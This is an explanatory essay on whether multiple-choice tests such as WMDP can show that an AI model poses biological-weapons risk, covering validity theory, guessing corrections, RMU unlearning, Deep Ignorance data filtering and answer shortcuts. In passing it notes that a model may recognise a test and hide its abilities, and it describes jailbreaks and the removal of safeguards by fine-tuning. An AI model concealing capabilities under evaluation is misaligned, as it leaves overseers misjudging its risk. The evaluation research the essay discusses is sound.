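# Can multiple-choice knowledge tests support claims that an AI model is dangerous?

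## From a test score to a claim about danger

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do, or help a person do, that would make severe harm more likely. Much of this testing concerns biological weapons. The only direct measurement of that danger would be an attack, so developers use proxy tests, which measure a substitute for something they cannot safely or cheaply measure. The proxy is often a written exam. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

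Suppose a new model answers 85 of 100 questions about hazardous biology correctly. Readers could take this result as a warning or as proof that the model has learned textbook material. Which interpretation is right depends on further assumptions, most of which concern people and laboratories more than the model.

### The multiple-choice format

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that a program marks automatically. The standard form, in which the model picks one of four options, follows MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students gathered its 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. The program shows the model a question with options A to D, sometimes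 after up to five solved examples, and takes the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing yields 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% and untrained online workers 34.5%. The researchers estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free-form writing is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. The format is still in use. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) draws on four-option MMLU answers from 4,272 models, and WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, also uses multiple-choice questions. Cost explains much of the appeal. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a sufficiently large laboratory study with human participants costs millions.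 A developer can also rerun a benchmark on every new model.

### The chain of inference

Between the score and a claim about danger lie five inferences, one for each arrow:

score → knowledge → usable advice → a person who can ask for it and act on it → completed task → harm in the world

A score overstates a model's knowledge when the model can pick the right option without knowing the answer. Blind guessing is easy to correct for. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 85% corresponds to *k* = 80%, and a score of 55% to *k* = 40%. But the options often reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose among the options without ever seeing the question. It scored 39% on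 MMLU, and 41% on a ten-option successor where chance would give 10%. If the formula uses 39% instead of 25% for guessing, a score of 85% still corresponds to knowing about 75% of the answers, but a score of 55% corresponds to only about 26%. This correction is rough, because a model that also sees the question may not use such clues.

One such clue, described in *BenchMarker* (2026), is an "odd one out", a single option that differs in kind from the others. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that models can also infer the question from the options, which takes some reasoning. Leaked questions in the training data inflate scores as well. Scores can also understate capability. SecureBio treats them as typically a lower bound, because better elicitation (using prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance) can raise them considerably, and because a model may recognise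 a test and conceal what it can do.

A model that does well on a multiple-choice test may still be unable to give useful advice. Picking a correct statement from a list is easier than producing one, and Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on hard mathematics problems. Agreement between multiple-choice marks and marks for free-form answers was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit on the multiple-choice version but not for its free-form answer. Knowing a rule also differs from applying it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the order of arithmetic operations but still completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. Current models are far past that mistake, but the distinction still matters in practical work, where useful advice has to fit a particular person's equipment and errors. A model may also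 refuse to share what it knows.

Benchmark questions are complete and well phrased, whereas real users have to work out what to ask. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning to paid online workers, who could consult one of two chatbots. When the chatbot alone had to answer with a single letter, its score differed from the accuracy of people working with it by 21 percentage points on average. When it could answer in free text, the difference fell to 10 points. On that free-text measure the stronger model led the weaker one by 25 points, but the lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 among people who tried the question themselves first. Users wrote ambiguous requests, and they sometimes caught the chatbot's mistakes. The figures do not transfer to hazardous biology, because these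 were school and college exercises and both models are now old, but they give good reason to doubt that a model's score can be used to measure how well a person performs with its help.

A person with good advice may still fail in the laboratory. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, including hand skills learned by practice. A multiple-choice test generally cannot measure hand skills. How much these skills matter is disputed. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate their importance, because virologists do not rank them well above the other obstacles, and because some tacit knowledge does not involve the hands and can be tested in writing. Equipment is a separate barrier, since a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice.

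Even someone who can complete a laboratory task is still some way from causing harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of steps from malicious intention to release, with access to information near the beginning. It concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk, but newer models have long since replaced them. The sequence remains more relevant than that conclusion, because harm also requires someone who intends it, can obtain the materials and isn't stopped.

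### What validity applies to

Educational testers have worked on this kind of problem for decades. They use "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and "external validity" for the degree to which a result holds with other people, tasks and conditions. Construct validity concerns only the step from score to knowledge if a developer calls its 100 questions a test of biological knowledge, but it concerns every step from score to danger if the developer calls them a test of danger.

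In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick wrote that validity belongs to the meaning people attach to test scores and the actions they base on them, and is "not a property of the test". The same questions can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another. Messick described two general threats to validity. The first is that a test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, as a biology quiz does if it is meant to measure danger but leaves out hands-on ability, equipment and intentions. The second is that something irrelevant may affect the score. Clues in the answer options and familiar material can raise it. Needless obstacles can lower it, such as excessive reading demands in a test of subject knowledge, which is Messick's example, or clumsy prompting in a test of an AI model.

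Michael Kane, who directed research for the organisation that develops US bar examinations, turned the idea into a working method. In *The Role of Licensure Tests* (2005), he told examiners to look for flaws in the chain of inferences from a candidate's performance to the decision about the candidate. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation across the test setting, extrapolation to real-world performance, and implications for a decision. Kane (2009) also advised keeping claims modest, because ambitious interpretations need more evidence.

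Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry the method over to AI and put it in a formula:

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M* is the measurement, *A* is a set of added assumptions and *I* is the inference the researcher wants to draw. The researcher states *I*, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows *I* to what the evidence supports. For the model with 85 correct answers, *I* might be "this model would get about 85% of similar questions right". *A* then needs to include little more than that the questions are a fair and large enough sample and that the model did not train on them. To infer that "this model makes an attack more likely", the researcher needs assumptions that cover every arrow in the chain.

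Some theorists object to this approach. The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if variation in the construct causes the variation in scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds that Messick and Kane's account makes validity extremely broad and gives little help in defining the construct. The objection is a good one for the step from score to knowledge, because an experiment can settle the causal question of whether knowledge or clues produced the right answers. It has less force for the step to danger, which is hardly a trait inside the model. How dangerous a model is also depends on who has access to it and what safeguards surround it.

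*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Tests of hazardous knowledge are especially hard to validate. Researchers can check a medical benchmark against real patient records, as *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) does, but checking a weapons benchmark in the same way would require records of attacks.

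### Three claims that people run together

"The model knows hazardous facts" is a claim about the model alone, and a well-built written test can support it.

The claim that a model raises a person's chance of success is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the internet alone. To support it, researchers need to have people attempt a task and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Peppin and colleagues describe an early exercise that lacked this comparison. In 2023, a few small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to a biological attack, and the researchers warned that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Nobody had checked what similar students could find with a search engine. When the RAND Corporation ran a study with 45 participants and an internet-only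 group, the plans of those who also had a language model did not score significantly higher. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so neither can settle whether present systems provide uplift. But the students could have gotten accurate information from a chatbot without gaining anything over an ordinary search.

A claim that a model raises the risk of harm is about marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools and models. Marginal risk depends on how many people intend harm and how close they already are to being able to cause it. A model that helps novices a lot may add little risk if they still can't cause harm with its help. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders would more likely be people who were almost capable without AI, and a little help could be enough for them.

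### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling in a dangerous capability means concluding from evidence that a model has it, and ruling one out means concluding that the model lacks it. A knowledge test is much better suited to ruling out. Suppose knowing the relevant facts is necessary for a model to give uplift on some task. Then a model without that knowledge gives no uplift, but a model with it may not give any either, because the later links may still fail.

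Bar examinations rely on the same asymmetry. Kane calls the tested competence "necessary but not sufficient" for good practice. A lawyer who didn't know contract law would put clients at risk, but knowing it does not make a lawyer effective. Similarly, Ho and Berg write that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while a good score is "highly ambiguous".

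A low score rules out dangerous help only if it reflects missing knowledge rather than poor elicitation, and if the model could not help without that knowledge. The second condition can fail because a person can look up facts elsewhere and use the model for planning or for working out why an experiment failed. A low score on textbook facts therefore rules out only the help that would have come through those facts.

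An AI company's incentives also differ from those of a bar exam candidate, who wants to pass. A low score is convenient for the company, and Ho and Berg observe that companies have a reason to test too little or to underreport. SecureBio also stresses that wrongly ruling out a biological risk does far more harm than a false alarm. Faults that lower a score therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the clues that raise it, which researchers on multiple-choice tests have studied extensively. A test also stops being useful for ruling out risk once it is saturated, meaning that leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Ho and Berg found that most published biology benchmarks of this type had saturated by June 2025.

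Nine cases give evidence on different steps in the chain. WMDP and the Deep Ignorance study give evidence on the step from score to knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems, on the step from knowledge to usable advice. Safety frameworks are the published policies in which developers state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They go directly from a score to a decision, so they depend on every step. The decisions on Claude Opus 4, and on Nova Premier, Code World Model and Beam, show how developers have tried to rule out danger in practice. Studies in which novices answer biology questions with an AI's help test the step from advice to a person who can use it, and studies of novices in a real laboratory test the step to a completed task. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare answers to knowledge questions with performance of the task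 itself. None of the biological cases tests the final step, from a completed task to harm.

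## WMDP: a public test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is one of the three public benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often in companies' biological risk testing. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI recruited academics and technical consultants to write it and released it in March 2024. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the launch announcement, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. Development cost more than $200,000, or about $55 per question in the final set.

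At the time, most tests of hazardous knowledge were private. A company might check whether its model could help with one route to a weapon, but outsiders could not repeat the check or use it to work on a remedy. Li and colleagues also thought such tests too narrow, because a model that did poorly on a few routes might still help with others.

### Writing the questions

The question writers began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model might help. In biology, the steps run from the idea for an attack through design, construction and testing to release. The writers then drafted questions that someone working through those steps might need to answer, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

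Li and colleagues distinguished general textbook knowledge, specialist knowledge close to a weapon, and knowledge of how to make the weapon itself. They wrote questions on the specialist knowledge, because publishing questions and answers on the most dangerous level would have helped attackers. Some of this knowledge is research that a person would have to understand before attempting something worse, some is on the same topic as sensitive material but less hazardous, and the rest concerns single components of a weapon. The researchers expected a model without this specialist knowledge to lack much of the more dangerous knowledge too.

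The team then dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check the whole set against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions for containing sensitive information and kept them as a private set. The only questions the writers added about the release of a pathogen, the last step in the biology threat model, were about historical programmes.

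WMDP therefore covers the most dangerous knowledge least. Messick would have called the test too narrow, although the narrowness was deliberate. It matters less if scores on the public questions track scores on the withheld ones, and Li and colleagues checked this with a small open model, Zephyr-7B. Its accuracy on the 122 private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after a treatment meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This is useful evidence that the score carries over to more sensitive facts, but it comes from a single model, and the private questions came from the same project in the same format. Li and colleagues cite the experiment as a demonstration that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use", which goes too far because the experiment tested only how well a model answered questions.

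### What a score was meant to show

Elsewhere, Li and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They suggested that biosecurity experts could more closely test models that score above some threshold, but did not specify the threshold.

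They also listed several weaknesses. A model that has memorised a fact may do as well as one that understands it. Memorisation is likely in biology because many of the questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training. The questions do not test whether a model would give the information to a user in a helpful and timely way. They also stay fixed as threats change.

A common objection to testing knowledge is that equipment and materials are the real obstacle to making a biological weapon. Li and colleagues gave three replies: automation and outsourced laboratory work may reduce that obstacle, some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and knowledge of a more dangerous threat raises the expected damage even if most attempts fail. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't show how much danger a given amount of knowledge adds. The third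 also holds only if some attempts get past the other obstacles.

Opinions also differ on what kind of knowledge the questions test. Li and colleagues say the biology set covers some tacit knowledge, such as what a person needs to work out why an experiment failed. Ho and Berg think the items often resemble science quiz questions and test hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. They present this as their opinion, but the sample biology question in Li and colleagues' paper supports it. That question asks for one published detail about a virus grown in the laboratory and offers four short codes as options, so a model either recalls the detail or guesses.

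Ho and Berg suggest that WMDP's questions may cover scattered facts because Li and colleagues built the test partly to find out whether researchers can remove a body of knowledge from a model. Such questions suit that purpose well enough.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers mostly protect their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, but users can get past this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat refusals. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, so that even a jailbroken model cannot provide it. The idea first gained attention in privacy law, which lets people ask companies to delete their data. Li and colleagues applied it to whole fields of hazardous knowledge.

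Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers need two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. They then train the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = average over hazardous text of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* × average over ordinary text of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

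Here *M*(*t*) stands for the activations of the model being trained, at one chosen layer, for token *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) for those of the original model. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push along it, and *α* sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers have difficulty processing. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, close to their original values. An earlier version called CUT pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. The team found that the effect came from the size of the push, so a random direction worked just as well.

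Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity in three open models. The scores before and after RMU are percentages, and blind guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
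| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The effect was large and fairly selective. Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions, which the team had not tried to unlearn, stayed at 45.8%. Of three older methods the team tried on Zephyr, the most effective in biology lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost seven points. But RMU also removed most of the models' ordinary knowledge of virology, which doctors and vaccine researchers need. The hazardous biology text used to train RMU included the papers from which the writers had drawn their questions, though not the questions themselves, so the fall in the score may exaggerate how much other hazardous knowledge the models lost.

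A low score after unlearning is poor evidence that the knowledge is permanently gone. Some of the original checks were encouraging. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the treated models' activations, but it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would break through a model's refusals. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the treated version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The launch announcement said without qualification that jailbreaking fails after unlearning, but this experiment used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. When the team trained a treated model further on the hazardous cybersecurity text, its score recovered. The model may have relearned the material from that text rather than recovered hidden knowledge. The difference hardly matters for a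 model that anyone can download and retrain, and Li and colleagues say that RMU does not protect such models.

Later researchers found faults in the measurement itself. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with the name of a virus that is common in the hazardous text. The right answer was still there, yet the accuracy of Zephyr treated with RMU collapsed. The treated model was apparently reacting to a word, a much cruder change than forgetting a subject. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success, because it doesn't measure what a model writes when it answers freely. It can also hide damage to a model's general abilities. They recommend adding open questions. WMDP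 is still a standard test for new methods, including the one Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

### Correcting for guesses

A WMDP score includes some lucky guesses. The correction for blind guessing, turned round to give the share *k* of answers that a model knows, is

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 40% then means that the model knows 20% of the answers, and a score of 60% means that it knows 47%. A model that scores 60% therefore knows more than twice as many answers as one that scores 40%, although its score is only 1.5 times as high. On the same assumption, RMU cut the share of biology answers that Zephyr knows from 52% to 8%.

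However, a model may also answer from partial knowledge or from something false it has learned. With partial knowledge, it can often reject one option and then guess among the other three. If it has learned something false, it confidently picks a wrong answer and does worse than a guesser. The table shows the share of answers a model would know under each assumption.

| Score | Guesses among all four options | Rejects one wrong option, guesses among three | Always wrong when it does not know |
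|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 47% | 40% | 60% |
| 85% | 80% | 78% | 85% |

The assumptions make little difference at a score of 85%, but at 40% the estimates range from 10% to 40%. The correction is therefore least reliable for the low scores a developer would want to use to rule out a danger.

Some questions can also be answered from clues in the options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) keeps only 868 of the 1,273 biology questions after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. Such clues may explain why Zephyr still scored 31.2% after RMU. Blind guessing on 1,273 questions would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95 out of 100 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but the roughly six points above the 25% expected from guessing could come from clues as easily as from knowledge.

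Even a perfect correction would give only the share of these questions that a model can answer. It would not show whether the missing answers are the ones an attacker would need. A model could know 80% of the answers and lack an essential fact, or know 20% and have all the facts that matter for one route to a weapon.

### From hazardous knowledge to dangerous capabilities

The benchmark's name includes the word "proxy", and Li and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge, but later in the paper they call it a benchmark of "hazardous capabilities". *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the broader label, reporting accuracy on WMDP under the heading "Dangerous Capabilities". Dombrowski co-wrote the WMDP paper, so unfamiliarity with the test does not explain the change.

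The toolkit, from the research organisation FAR.AI, addresses a real problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with a little further training, so a test of the model as released may give false comfort. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

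For the second number, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 harmful questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automatic marker judged whether the tested model complied or refused. In Meta's Llama 3 family, biology accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed.

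The researchers use WMDP because its questions are generally harmless and models rarely refuse them, so they can measure a model's ability separately from its willingness to answer. Refusals are indeed rare. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety assessment of a coding model, only one of four models refused any questions, and it refused 0.6% of the biology questions (about eight) and 1.7% of the chemistry questions (about seven). The toolkit also keeps refusals from affecting the score, because it records whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, even where the model would otherwise have refused. If refusals had been lowering scores, accuracy should have risen sharply once the safeguards were removed.

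Models rarely refuse WMDP questions because the questions are harmless, so a low score is unlikely to result from refusals. This makes the score a better measure of knowledge, but not of dangerous capability. Answering harmless questions correctly reveals little about how well a model could help with something harmful.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance still does not measure how much a model can help. The researchers wrote no reference answers to their 1,111 questions, and their compliance measure does not establish whether the advice was correct. The product relies instead on accuracy on different, easier questions, which includes lucky guesses. A model with no knowledge of biology that complied with 95% of requests would score 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, even though it could not help at all. Corrected for guessing, the largest Llama model scores about twice as high as the smallest (80%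 against 40%), whereas its raw score is only about one and a half times as high. The toolkit's main finding, that removing safeguards matters more in larger models, holds after this correction and looks somewhat stronger, but the absolute values mean much less.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a serious security risk. They call their measure "only a proxy" and warn that it may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. In their case study, they describe WMDP as an estimate of knowledge, which is the better description. Readers who see only the heading or the charts get the stronger claim without these qualifications.

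Others who use or discuss the test have kept to the narrower description. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer benchmark of scientific misuse, lists WMDP as a test of recall only. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes WMDP's chemistry questions in a developer's safety assessment, but states that they do not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

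## Deep Ignorance: scoring well without the knowledge

Unlearning methods such as RMU start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, so a low WMDP score afterwards may only mean that the model has trouble expressing what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) avoided this problem by removing the material from the training data and comparing models trained with and without it. The models trained without it still scored about 40% on WMDP, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so either the filter had missed some of the material or some questions could be answered without it.

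### Filtering the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the general web, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked questions. The team trained the unfiltered baseline only until it passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and used its remaining resources for filtering. These models are weak by current standards. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four larger models scored between 78% and 86% on the same questions.

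To make the filter's word list, a language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous topics that the WMDP team had collected. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the later material. The weak filter treated the web text the same way, but in the later material a second program reviewed the suspect documents and put back those it judged harmless, so the filter removed only about 5% of that material. In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of everything it caught was harmless.

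Filtering did little damage to other knowledge. The baseline scored 44.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one. The table gives the biology scores for these models and for Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable Meta model of similar size. The last three columns come from the team's attempts to find out how much of each score reflected knowledge.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 questions with suspected shortcuts | 868 remaining questions | 1,076 questions with options hidden |
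|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

### Questions that give away their answers

An invented question shows how a test can reward someone who knows nothing about the subject. The question is about a lighthouse that doesn't exist, so no one could know the answer.

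Why did the keeper of Tarn Quay lighthouse repaint the tower in 1911?

- A. Boredom
- B. A storm
- C. The old white paint was hard to see against the snow, so ships could not find the tower in winter
- D. A wager

Most readers will choose C, and would probably do so without seeing the question, because it is the longest option and the only one that gives a full explanation. Question writers easily fall into this pattern because a correct answer often needs detail to be clearly correct, while a wrong one can be short.

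WMDP has the same weakness. Deep Ignorance found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Three language models that were shown the options without the questions scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. Blind, independent guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the best model's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out. The paper flags these 405 questions and calls the other 868 the robust subset.

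A model that gets the answer from the options alone may still have the knowledge, since it may have worked out the missing question. *BenchMarker*, an audit of multiple-choice tests, treats working out the question as much less of a problem than relying on a superficial clue. It has models guess both the missing question and the answer, and flags an item only if they get the answer right and the question wrong. O'Brien's team did not make this distinction, and their scores suggest that it matters. The strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, lowered the score by 24 points on the questions they had flagged but by less than 9 on the others. If superficial clues had been enough to answer the flagged questions, the filter should hardly have affected them. Models can probably answer many of these questions by combining clues with some biology, so the robust subset leaves out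 some evidence of knowledge along with the clues.

Shortcuts also distort middling scores much more than high ones. The best model in the *Code World Model* assessment got 86.4% of all 1,273 questions right. Even if it got every flagged question right through clues alone, it must have answered about 80% of the others correctly. The unfiltered baseline scored 52.8%, so on the same assumption it would have needed only 31% of the others, which is not far above chance. The team has published the flagged questions on the *Deep Ignorance* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so anyone can check other models this way. Developers still report results for complete question sets, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does for chemistry.

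### Hiding the options

The filtered models still scored about 34% on the robust subset. Blind guessing on 868 questions would score between about 22% and 28% in 95 out of 100 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Either some knowledge got through the filter or some clues remained in the questions.

To separate these explanations, the researchers hid the options. They first dropped 197 questions that make no sense without them, such as those with an "all of the above" option. For each of the remaining 1,076, they gave the model only the question, and a program calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers as the next piece of text, corrected for length. The most probable answer counted as the model's choice. Because the model never received the four answers together, it could not compare them or pick the odd one out.

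In this format, known as cloze, the filtered models scored 24.4% and 26.8%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The baseline still scored 36.3%.

Corrected for guessing, the baseline's score on the full set corresponds to knowing 37% of the answers and the strongly filtered model's to knowing 20%, so the filter seems to have removed a little under half of the knowledge. On the robust subset, which drops the flagged questions, the figures are lower, 24% and 13%, but the loss is again a little under half. With the options hidden, the figures are 15% and zero, so the filter seems to have removed all of the knowledge. Hiding the options therefore changed the estimate of how well the filter worked far more than dropping the flagged questions did.

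The models' actual knowledge could lie between what their scores with visible and hidden options suggest. Visible options leave clues that the three models did not all find, and they let a model use partial knowledge to reject wrong answers. Hidden options may make a model look more ignorant than it is, since it can know a fact and still expect different wording. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26 points lower when the options were hidden, and it seems unlikely that losing the clues explains the whole drop. However, the baseline faced the same difficulties as the filtered models and beat them in every format, which is good evidence that filtering removed knowledge, but not that it removed all of it.

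Another possible explanation was that the filter had also removed exam-style text, leaving the filtered models less used to multiple-choice questions. Deep Ignorance tested this by training the baseline and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any with hazardous terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

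Two other experiments in the paper suggest that scores can rise without any new knowledge. In one, the researchers searched for changes to the models' internal activations that would make the models answer a small set of practice questions correctly. These changes then raised scores on other questions when the options were visible, but not when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect they found a general trick for multiple-choice questions rather than buried knowledge.

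In the other experiment, the team had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and added the rewritten papers to the training data, hoping the false information would prevent models from learning the true information. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers speculate that text full of biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some true information may also have remained, because one version of the rewriting deliberately kept common knowledge.

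### Letting the model write its own answer

Cloze still limits a model to four prepared answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend asking the question without options and having a second model check whether the response matches a reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, a very small checking model scored 0.97 out of 1 for agreement with the correct marks, while a model hundreds of times larger that judged the answers without a reference scored only 0.72. The researchers also found that marking with a reference answer costs no more than a multiple-choice test, which weakens one of the main arguments for multiple choice. Under this method, some models changed places in the rankings, and benchmarks that had looked nearly saturated showed more room for improvement. The method needs questions specific enough to have one identifiable answer.

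Rewriting the options is a less reliable remedy. After critics found an "odd one out" problem in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its makers released a version with only two options per question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on these options without the questions, and it still chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The most direct recent comparison in biology is the RAND Corporation's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 61 questions about which biological software suits a given job. They gave each one to seven recent models that could search the web, once with 53 options and once with none. Thirty-two questions were about a tool's function in isolation, and 29 described a particular design goal.

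On the questions about functions, six of the seven models scored above 80% in the multiple-choice format, and all seven scored only marginally lower without options. Scores on the questions with a design goal were lower in both formats, and models generally did better with options there too. These results seem to conflict with the large format effects in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests differ. RAND's test had 53 options, so a blind guess is right about 2% of the time if one answer is correct. The options were only names of tools, which gave a model little to compare. In the open-ended version, markers also accepted suitable tools that were not on the list. Refused questions earned no marks in either version, which complicates both sets of scores. RAND's result suggests that a multiple-choice test can come close to an open-ended one if its options offer few clues, although the more lenient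 open-ended marking may have hidden part of the difference.

The lower scores on questions with a design goal matter at least as much for claims about danger. They suggest that knowing what a tool does is easier than choosing one for a purpose. Lee and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the gap, because they wrote the two sets of questions separately and one may be harder. Some models also refused many of the questions with a design goal, but scores fell even for models that answered nearly everything.

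### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Errors in the answer key can make a knowledgeable model look ignorant. One WMDP question printed in *Deep Ignorance* asks why microbiologists and historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. The key gives option A, but option C also looks defensible and option D is "Both A and C", so a well-informed model might choose D and be marked wrong. A single question doesn't show how common such errors are in WMDP, but *BenchMarker* found them in other benchmarks. For a harder successor to MMLU, a language model wrote extra options meant to be wrong, and some were correct. Across the 12 benchmarks in the audit, items with several writing errors, which include having more than one right answer, tended to lower models' scores.

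Errors in the answer key matter most for high scores. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that knows every answer scores 95%, while a model that guesses still scores 25%. A few errors are therefore unlikely to explain a score low enough to suggest that a model is safe. But they limit how high a model can score through knowledge alone, and a model that scores well above that limit has probably seen the key, since it has to repeat the key's mistakes.

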